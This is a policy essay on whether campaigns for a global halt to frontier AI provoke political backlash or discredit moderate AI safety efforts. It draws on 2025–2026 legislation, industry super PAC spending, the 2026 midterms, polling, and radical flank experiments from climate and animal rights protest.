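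Whether candour helps to pass laws is a separate question. A second reader objected that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and could not see who would have switched to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at the threat of extinction, not the same bill with harsher terms. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, and more useful if it did pass, though he said hindsight might be affecting his memory.

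This reply concedes the objector's main point. Soares would have accepted a lower chance of a law in return for a better debate, and that trade looks attractive largely because the governor vetoed the milder bill anyway. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law, and Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. Several states have since enacted modest frontier safety laws, so modest bills can evidently pass.

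People who deal with policymakers disagree about whether radical proposals backfire. *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 post on AI policy strategy, argued that they can make a whole side look unreasonable to officials with little time to judge. Someone who had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings replied that none had complained of radical ideas. They disliked visitors who were uninformed or rude, or who had nothing concrete to ask for. The response was that a more radical proposal takes more explaining, so its advocates have more chances to look uninformed. Both could be right, in which case the damage would come mostly from radical demands made badly.

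### If catastrophe is the default

In May, MIRI (2026) wrote that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Its researchers had compared four ways of governing AI, and according to MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026), a halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm. If they are right, campaigners have little to lose by alienating moderates, because the laws moderates would have passed could not have made the world safe.

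A high default risk makes any measure that reduces it more valuable, so it does not by itself show that campaigning pays even without a halt. If the chance of catastrophe is 80% and good oversight would cut it by a quarter, a campaign that prevented that oversight would add 20 percentage points of risk. If the chance is 10%, the same loss would add 2.5 points. The argument therefore also needs the premise that measures short of a halt would do almost nothing. MIRI believes this, but other people who are just as worried about the present course may not.

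The plan for a verified slowdown that Axios described in July comes from people who call the status quo "really scary". They think a slowdown would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, as well as job losses and the concentration of power. Amodei also thinks slower progress could help greatly. Nobody has tested these judgements, or MIRI's, on superhuman systems. If the slowdown's supporters are right, a campaign that made a slowdown harder to agree on would do serious harm, and the harm would be greatest if the risk is as high as MIRI says.

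MIRI's own goals also depend on political goodwill. In 2024 it asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the controls and procedures that would let them stop development later. Politicians would have to agree to both the off-switch and a halt. If a failed campaign made them less willing to listen, it would reduce the chance of the one outcome MIRI considers safe.

This argument is also hard to combine with PauseAI's. An organised public is valuable whatever law results only if lesser laws reduce the risk appreciably, and in that case losing them would do real harm. If they are nearly worthless, losing them does little harm, but a campaign that wins only such laws has gained little.

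The choice between small victories and a halt also depends on how much time remains. The 2024 post favoured small victories, such as the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, because each one builds offices and expertise and makes the next step smaller. Its author conceded that if only about three years remained, a 2% chance of a policy that would work might be the better bet, though with five years the gradual approach still looked stronger. Events since then have strengthened the campaigners' case on both points. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that small victory did not last, and by September 2026 Amodei was warning of danger within a year. But a short deadline is also a problem for a halt, because a treaty would probably take longer than domestic safety rules.

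## Whether demands for a halt provoke a political backlash

Much of the harm that critics expect from a failed campaign would come through backlash. A rule that makes an AI company report on its safety testing takes some staff time, whereas a halt would end the business its investors are paying for. Investors therefore have reason to spend heavily on preventing a halt, and they can use the same political fund to fight the reporting rule. Demanding a halt also gives the rule's opponents something to attack, as Leicht warned. If one party takes up the cause, politicians in the other have a reason to attack it, their voters tend to follow them, and a bill that had support from both parties can no longer pass.

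Each of these steps is plausible, but the campaign is responsible only for the opposition it adds. Even if nobody had ever asked for a halt, AI companies would dislike many rules, and Republicans and Democrats would argue about them.

### Amodei's claim

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blamed a political backlash partly on people who share his worries about AI. When concern about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He said they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He thought anyone could already see at the time that this would provoke a backlash, and that the issue would split people along cultural lines and end in gridlock. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, AI's opportunities rather than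 its risks were driving many political decisions, although the danger was much closer than in 2023.

The passage cites no politician who changed position, and no bill that failed, because of those voices. It also doesn't separate the effect of their tone from the effect of their demands. Campaigners can ask for a halt in sober language or for only a reporting rule in prophetic language, so evidence about the effect of tone doesn't settle the effect of demands, or vice versa.

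Near the end of the essay, Amodei instead attributes the political failure to money. Anthropic had argued for chip export controls and for what he considered judicious regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected both. With trillions of dollars a year at stake, he writes, "even the simplest measures" struggle. If so, mild proposals might have failed in 2025 whatever anyone had demanded in 2023.

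He also observed that the public, unlike policymakers, seemed very concerned about AI's risks, which he found encouraging. The backlash he had in mind was therefore mostly among officials, and a campaign could provoke it without losing voters' support.

### Why policy turned in 2025

The order of events doesn't fit his claim very well. American policy moved towards regulation for well over a year after the open letter of March 2023. President Biden issued his executive order on AI that October, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Policy changed direction in January 2025, when Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The new administration had reason enough to oppose a Democratic president's order without a halt campaign.

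Halt demands might have had a slower effect by helping to persuade Trump's advisers and donors, while he was still a candidate, that AI safety was an enemy cause. Evidence of this might appear in what they said and wrote in 2023 and 2024, but Amodei cites none.

The issue had not split along party lines by the summer of 2025 either. That July, ninety-nine senators, including almost every Republican, voted to reject the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Blocking a measure takes less agreement than passing one, but a thoroughly polarised Senate would not have voted that way.

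Rivalry with China is another cause of the hostility that is independent of the campaign. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, five months before the open letter. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's position to his view of AI as a contest with China that America must win with as little regulation as possible. But the rivalry makes a halt easier to attack than a reporting rule, because stopping, unlike filing reports, would plainly give up an American lead. If the campaign did add to the hostility, it probably did so by giving opponents this argument.

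### Where the industry spent its money

Commercial interest is easier to trace, because political committees in the United States have to report their election spending. In August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future started with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as backers. The network planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. According to Common Dreams, it went on to raise $125 million.

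Quartz reported that Leading the Future was trying to push aside people who think AI threatens human survival, which fits the backlash theory. The group's main policy aim, a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, fits less well. Leading the Future and a Meta super PAC supporting friendly state legislators both launched a month after the Senate refused to block those laws. The donors may also have feared a halt, but state laws, which require far less, were the more immediate problem.

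The founders also had a model in Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It punished candidates who wanted regulation the industry disliked and gave money to allies and possible allies (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) counts $170 million in spending by crypto groups on the 2026 midterms. That is more than twice what all the AI groups spent, even though crypto companies faced no comparable movement for a worldwide halt. Since an industry will evidently spend that much to avoid ordinary financial regulation, the AI industry would probably have spent heavily even without the threat of a halt, though perhaps less than it did.

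Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and puts the total at $72.3 million. In her breakdown, groups that want stronger safeguards, or that object to the industry's power, outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

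One of the main groups on the second side is Public First, a network that started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, although Sledge reports that the company does not allow the nonprofit to spend its money on elections. So the industry did not unite on one side. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers, which a company can follow and stay in business, whereas a halt would stop Anthropic's development along with everyone else's. A serious attempt to pass a halt might therefore bring the two sides together against it, but nobody knows, because no such bill has come close to passing.

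Leading the Future's biggest fight was with a moderate. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, a transparency law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

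The White House was equally hard on a modest proposal from its own party. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He defied the pressure, made the industry's money a campaign issue, and won election to the state senate.

### How Washington answered the call for a slowdown

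Trump had made up his mind before industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. He dismissed fears of extinction outright on 10 September, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 13 September he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

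Trump was harsher the next day. In a social media post reproduced in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March and still chair of the president's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down by themselves, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could agree not to build it. He objected to their asking the government for a waiver of antitrust law and, as he saw it, an approval process that would replace product liability (the law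 that makes companies pay for harm their products cause). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration was just as dismissive of the waiver.

These replies are poor evidence of a backlash against the halt campaign. In September Amodei avoided most of what he had criticised in January. He cited a recent incident, set out practical steps and ruled out a halt, but Trump still dismissed him. A defender of the backlash theory could say that the extremists of 2023 had already discredited the subject, and Trump did group the chief executives with opponents of data centres. But if the theory predicts hostility to moderates as well as extremists, no hostile response can count against it. Supporting the theory would require some sign that Trump or his advisers had the halt campaign in mind.

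### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. That would break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

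The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements, and they do not allege that the executives' safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they treat as proof of intent. The case is at an early stage, and as of 3 October no court had allowed the four plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

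Even a voluntary slowdown can evidently get companies into legal trouble, but the suit hardly counts against the halt campaign. It concerns an alleged agreement among competitors to hold back a product, whereas a protest group is asking Congress for a law. The plaintiffs also stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act, so a slowdown required by law would remove much of their argument. If fear of such suits keeps companies from coordinating, campaigners may even find it easier to argue for legislation.

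### The November elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 suggest that demands to stop AI did not turn voters against candidates who wanted to restrain the industry. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article published the next day in the AI policy publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's super PACs had failed and that pro-safety groups had won major victories. He expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less.

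The industry's election record was bad. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost the two other competitive races Gage lists, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

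But the industry had risked little in the November election. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

The pro-safety victory also needs qualifying. According to Gage, the Democrats Public First supported won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Two other groups together made eleven attempts to defeat a candidate and succeeded every time, but most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A group that chose its targets by party alone would have had almost as good a record.

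AI's effect on votes is uncertain. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thought AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, because people who care a great deal about AI may still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Voters were also angry with Republicans about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton.

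The results on data centres were less ambiguous. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, so even in Texas a Democrat could promise to stop something outright and still win. But people who vote against a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills, and a global halt was not on any ballot. A candidate who wanted to stop all frontier AI development might have done worse.

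### Whether the issue has split by party

Amodei also expected the issue to polarise, and the evidence for that is stronger. In YouGov's September survey, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Most of Public First's Republicans also lost, which leaves fewer people in the party who might help to carry a safety bill.

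A survey taken once cannot show when the gap opened. To connect it to the halt campaign, pollsters would need to have asked supporters of both parties the same question every year since before the open letter. A gap that widened in 2023 would support Amodei's view. If it widened only after January 2025, Trump would be the likelier cause, and if it widened in 2026, data centres would be.

Republican voters are probably closer to Democrats on safety rules than that survey suggests. The news site NOTUS mentions a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. If Republicans and Republican leaners made up 45% of respondents, more than half of them would have agreed even if the other 20% of respondents were all Republicans. By the same reasoning, the 86% support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll would mean that at least two-thirds of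 Republicans supported them. Resistance to safety rules therefore seems to come more from the party's leaders than from its voters.

One side can still pass laws on a polarised issue if it wins by enough. Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome determined opposition. He predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. Trump could veto it, and an override would take 67 senators, so at least eleven Republicans would have to defy him. Hashim thinks Trump may sign it instead, because he hates losing and because AI companies are softening their opposition. Trump is unpredictable, and if that guess is wrong, the result will look like the gridlock Amodei described, but the veto would be a more direct cause than anything campaigners said in 2023.

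### How to tell the causes apart

Comparing what the industry spends against modest bills with what it spends against halt proposals could help separate a backlash from ordinary opposition, but only if the proposals are about equally likely to pass. The $8.1 million spent against Bores suggests that companies fight modest rules hard. However, companies spend where they expect to lose something, and the RAISE Act became law while no halt bill has had a realistic chance. Low spending against halt proposals therefore would not show that companies mind them less.

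Data-centre moratoria may soon make that possible. They fall well short of a halt, but threaten the industry's growth, and voters approve them. After the elections, Hashim reports, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. If existential threats are what mobilise the industry, its political spending should rise far above the 2026 level before the 2028 elections, with much of the increase directed against politicians who support moratoria and less against those who want only reporting rules.

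Researchers could not tell from spending figures alone whether halt campaigners hurt moderates. Social scientists call a rise or fall in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more radical members a radical flank effect. Researchers could take a modest bill such as SB 1047, count how often its opponents mentioned a halt in advertisements and testimony, and check whether undecided legislators repeated the point. The count would exaggerate the campaign's influence where opponents used the halt as an excuse and would otherwise have found another.

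An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers would show a random half of a group of voters or, better, legislative staff a news story about people demanding a halt. They would then ask everyone in the group whether they support the same reporting law. Lower support among those who had read the story would directly measure backlash, and higher support would mean that the demand had made the law look reasonable. But the experiment would capture only first impressions. It would miss the decisions that donors and party leaders make over months, which are the most likely to block a bill.

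## Whether the campaign discredits wider concern about AI safety

Researchers have already run experiments on climate and animal rights campaigns to see whether a group with extreme demands or methods harms more moderate groups in the same cause. In AI, the moderates include scientists who study how models fail, officials who test them, and legislators who want safety rules but don't want to stop development. They could lose credibility because a predicted disaster hasn't happened, because opponents lump them in with radicals, or because some of the best-known people warning about AI also sell it.

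### Warnings that seem not to come true

Most research on false alarms concerns the weather. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings, using deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, a tornado killed or injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

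Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they had to infer that people had ignored the warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports contrary evidence from four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents of counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report protecting themselves. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people stop listening, even for tornadoes, a familiar danger whose false alarms are easy to count.

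It is harder to judge whether a warning about AI was false. A tornado warning covers a named area for a short time, so residents soon find out. MIRI's warning has no date and concerns superhuman AI, which nobody has built yet. A year without a disaster doesn't refute it, although many people will feel that it does. Forecasters regain trust each time a tornado follows a warning, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Only smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can restore trust in warnings about AI. And if safety measures prevent a disaster, the warning that prompted them will look like a false alarm.

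Campaigners who avoid dates are therefore unlikely to be suddenly and publicly proved wrong, but people may slowly lose interest. Amodei took that risk in September when he gave 6 to 12 months for a possible takeover of the internet, a period that ends between March and September 2027. He described what agents might be capable of, so he wouldn't strictly be wrong if no takeover happened, but few people will remember the wording. If the public treats his warning as a false alarm, the halt campaign may lose credibility over a prediction it didn't make.

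Saying less also has a downside. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning, and as a result missed more storms and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons still saw merit in having fewer false alarms. The case for speaking up should be stronger with AI because, as *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. That is a good reason for experts to tolerate false alarms, but the public may not tolerate them.

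One sign of fatigue is that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, although campaigners were talking about extinction more. The figures come from a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. People may have tired of the warnings, or they may have started using chatbots and found them harmless. The drop doesn't look permanent, because most Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll were concerned about human survival. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much concern has recovered.

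### Whether talk of extinction drowns out other harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even while people believe them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called such warnings "fearmongering" and wanted people to discuss the harms AI was already causing. If they are right, a campaign about extinction would draw attention away from people working on biased hiring software or deepfakes.

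*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

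Reading about catastrophe raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower their concern about present harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. The best evidence for *Nature*'s editors comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

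These experiments are large and careful, but they measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects in newspapers and legislatures, where space and time are limited. The headlines also described a danger without calling for a halt, and a reader who accepts the danger might still be put off by that demand.

Warning about extinction does seem to be a poor way to recruit people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The forum essay reports that on an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human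 extinction 14. The results for jobs differed between the two tests, but extinction did poorly in both. This is evidence of weak recruitment rather than lost credibility, since someone who won't sign a petition about extinction may still take AI safety seriously.

### What a radical neighbour does to moderates

Psychologists expect a radical group to affect a moderate one in one of two ways. People may find the moderates reasonable by comparison, which social scientists call a positive radical flank effect. Or they may assume that the whole movement is alike and think less of everyone in it, which is a negative radical flank effect. Either effect is hard to establish from observational studies, because a group may turn radical when moderates are already gaining support, and then appear to have caused the gain.

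*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each participant read about one campaigning group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and aims separately, which earlier work had not done.

In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw animal blood on streets and delivery trucks. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. It demanded either a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and heating or an end to all fossil fuels within a year.

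Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. They did make people identify somewhat more with the moderate animal rights group, but that result did not replicate in the climate experiment.

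A global halt is a radical aim, and most of its supporters pursue it by lawful means such as marches, letters and lobbying. The closest match in the experiments is a peaceful group with an extreme demand. Average support for the moderates was slightly higher next to such a group than next to a peaceful group with a mild demand (5.12 against 4.90, and 70.2 against 68.4), but radical aims had no significant effect overall. On this evidence, the demand for a halt should neither discredit moderates much, as Leicht fears, nor make them look much better, as Elmore hopes.

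Radical aims reduced support for the group that held them more than violent and disruptive tactics did. Support for the first animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. A campaign for an AI halt could therefore make itself unpopular without harming other groups concerned about AI safety.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Over a longer period, people may forget which group did what. The experiments also left out the moderates' opponents, who in reality can insist that the two groups are the same. The researchers think this could cancel the benefit or even reverse it. Leicht expects the halt campaign's opponents to equate it with moderate groups.

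### Just Stop Oil and the groups beside it

A British climate campaign offers a test outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes YouGov surveys of the same people before and after the blockade, 1,741 in the first round and 1,415 in the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

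A UN climate summit took place at the same time and could have produced the rise in support for Friends of the Earth by itself. The stronger evidence for an effect from Just Stop Oil is that people whose awareness of the group grew most also tended to show the largest increases in support. The effect was detectable but small. Support rose by 0.09 points for each added point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for a gain of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the average increase in support.

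Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil did not increase support for climate policies. The link was slightly negative, though it could easily have arisen by chance. There were also signs that people already unsympathetic to Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policy, while its sympathisers became more supportive. A moderate organisation can therefore gain supporters without increasing support for its policies, which are what advocates of AI safety rules mostly care about.

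Other climate studies mostly find that people blame the protesters, not the cause. In an experiment on obstructive protest, Joly, a researcher in Berlin, found that people disliked the tactics but did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests increased concern about climate change but reduced support for the activists who carried them out. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from showing British adults real news articles about such protests. But earlier work by Feinberg, who also worked on the 2022 experiments, suggested that extreme acts can put people off a whole movement.

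Politicians behaved differently from survey respondents. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined three years of press coverage and polling. Just Stop Oil wanted a ban on new oil and gas licences, which was also Labour's policy. Conservative ministers used this overlap to attack Labour, and one of them, Grant Shapps, called it the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, public opinion moved from favouring a ban to opposing it, mostly because Conservative voters changed their minds.

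This looks like the guilt by association that critics of the halt campaign fear. Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused the shift, since only 17 of the 250 people they surveyed could name the group's demand. They think voters were following the government, which was also arguing that Britain needed energy independence from Russia. By February 2025, supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents. The next month Just Stop Oil said it would end its disruptive protests and claimed that it had won its demand. The attack on Labour may have worked for a while, but it did not end the policy.

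Social Change Lab suggests that radicals probably help most in large movements, where people can easily tell the factions apart. Climate campaigners have this advantage over AI safety advocates. Friends of the Earth was familiar to the British public long before climate protesters climbed motorway gantries. Few voters could explain how PauseAI differs from Public First, so one group's reputation may well affect how people see the other.

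Nobody appears to have run comparable experiments on AI protests. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund application for money to test messages, Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on mobilising people around AI governance. Its 2026 trial compared messages about harms and did not test the effect of a march or a demand for a halt.

### The data-centre bill as a test

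The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026 is the closest American AI politics has come to a test of the radical flank effect. It would ban "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The ban would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it.

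According to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, the sponsors want that legislation to ensure that AI products are safe and effective, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and prevent data centres from raising electricity bills or harming communities and the environment. Until then, the United States would restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections. Because Congress would decide when those aims had been met, even a weak law could end the moratorium.

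*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, said on the first day that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Any benefit would therefore have to come from its influence on other proposals.

Leicht thinks the campaign could not help moderates, because he sees none who share its broad goals and propose gentler means. He says the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise, in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". He adds that a recent proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin, another moderate, barely seemed to address the same issues.

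The denunciations are weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. Moderates can gain from a more radical group by disowning it, and Simpson and colleagues mention this as one way a positive effect might arise. The denunciations may have made Warner and Fetterman look sensible. That would help AI safety only if they then supported safety rules, and Leicht has good reason to doubt that people who reject the premise will do so.

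His claim that no moderate wing exists is too strong. The sponsors of state frontier safety laws, Public First and Anthropic all want to pursue some of the same goals by gentler means. Berkowitz reports that on the day of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. These moderates could benefit if a construction ban made mandatory testing look mild, but nobody has shown that they have.

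The position also became more respectable than Leicht expected in March. Hinojosa's victory in Texas suggests that a Democrat no longer has to condemn the idea to seem electable.

Leicht's other objection has held up better. He wrote that even if moderates did borrow from the radicals, they would take the popular complaints about jobs and leave out the talk of catastrophe. Something like this happened to the presentation of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The first finding in its draft text is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the bill as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity. The Associated Press, however, summarised its purpose as protecting workers, consumers and the environment. When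 the House version followed on 24 June, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez opened her statement in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Safety remained on the list of subjects for the future law, next to the economy and the environment.

If voters think of the moratorium as a fight over power bills, the publicity will disappoint people who care mainly about extinction. But that perception also limits the damage, because a politician who mocks the moratorium then does little to discredit researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

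### Hunger strikes and an act of violence

UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) follows Guido Reichstadter, who helped found the protest group Stop AI and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days in a hunger strike against the AI companies. The protest took place on two continents and was covered by *Business Insider* and *The Verge*, among others, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond. A hunger strike is an extreme tactic, but it harms only the striker. The results of the 2022 experiments may not apply to it, because the radical groups in those experiments threatened other people or their property.

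In 2026, after an attack by a man named Moreno-Gama, Transformer reported that he had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. People who work on AI safety also condemned the attack, but some members of the wider public who dislike AI celebrated it.

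Anyone can join a public chat server, so the posts are weak evidence that PauseAI influenced him, but an opponent could still use them to connect the two. British coverage of Just Stop Oil shows how easily newspapers can disparage a campaign even without violence. Berglund and colleagues found that nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s print articles about the group contained words such as "zealots", "clowns" or "mayhem". As the group became better known, reporters quoted its members less and its critics more.

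The attack did not visibly discredit AI safety with voters. In the autumn, large majorities supported safety standards, and the industry's candidates did badly in November. Opinion might have been even more favourable without the attack, and a deadlier attack could do much more harm. Officials might also be less willing to meet campaigners for fear of being associated with the attack, and opinion polls would not show this.

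### Who profits from a slowdown

Critics direct the charge of self-interest mainly at company leaders. In an older version of the charge, a writer on the website Flux asked why the people building and profiting from AI were leading the talk of existential risk. One answer was that discussing a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote after Amodei's September essay that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) and concentrating power in Anthropic.

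In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require its rivals to adopt testing that it already does.

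Karpf is particularly doubtful about putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the law requires those supervisors, and that banks face large fines. He expects evaluators who have no legal power, and who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them are paid, to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron before the energy company collapsed.

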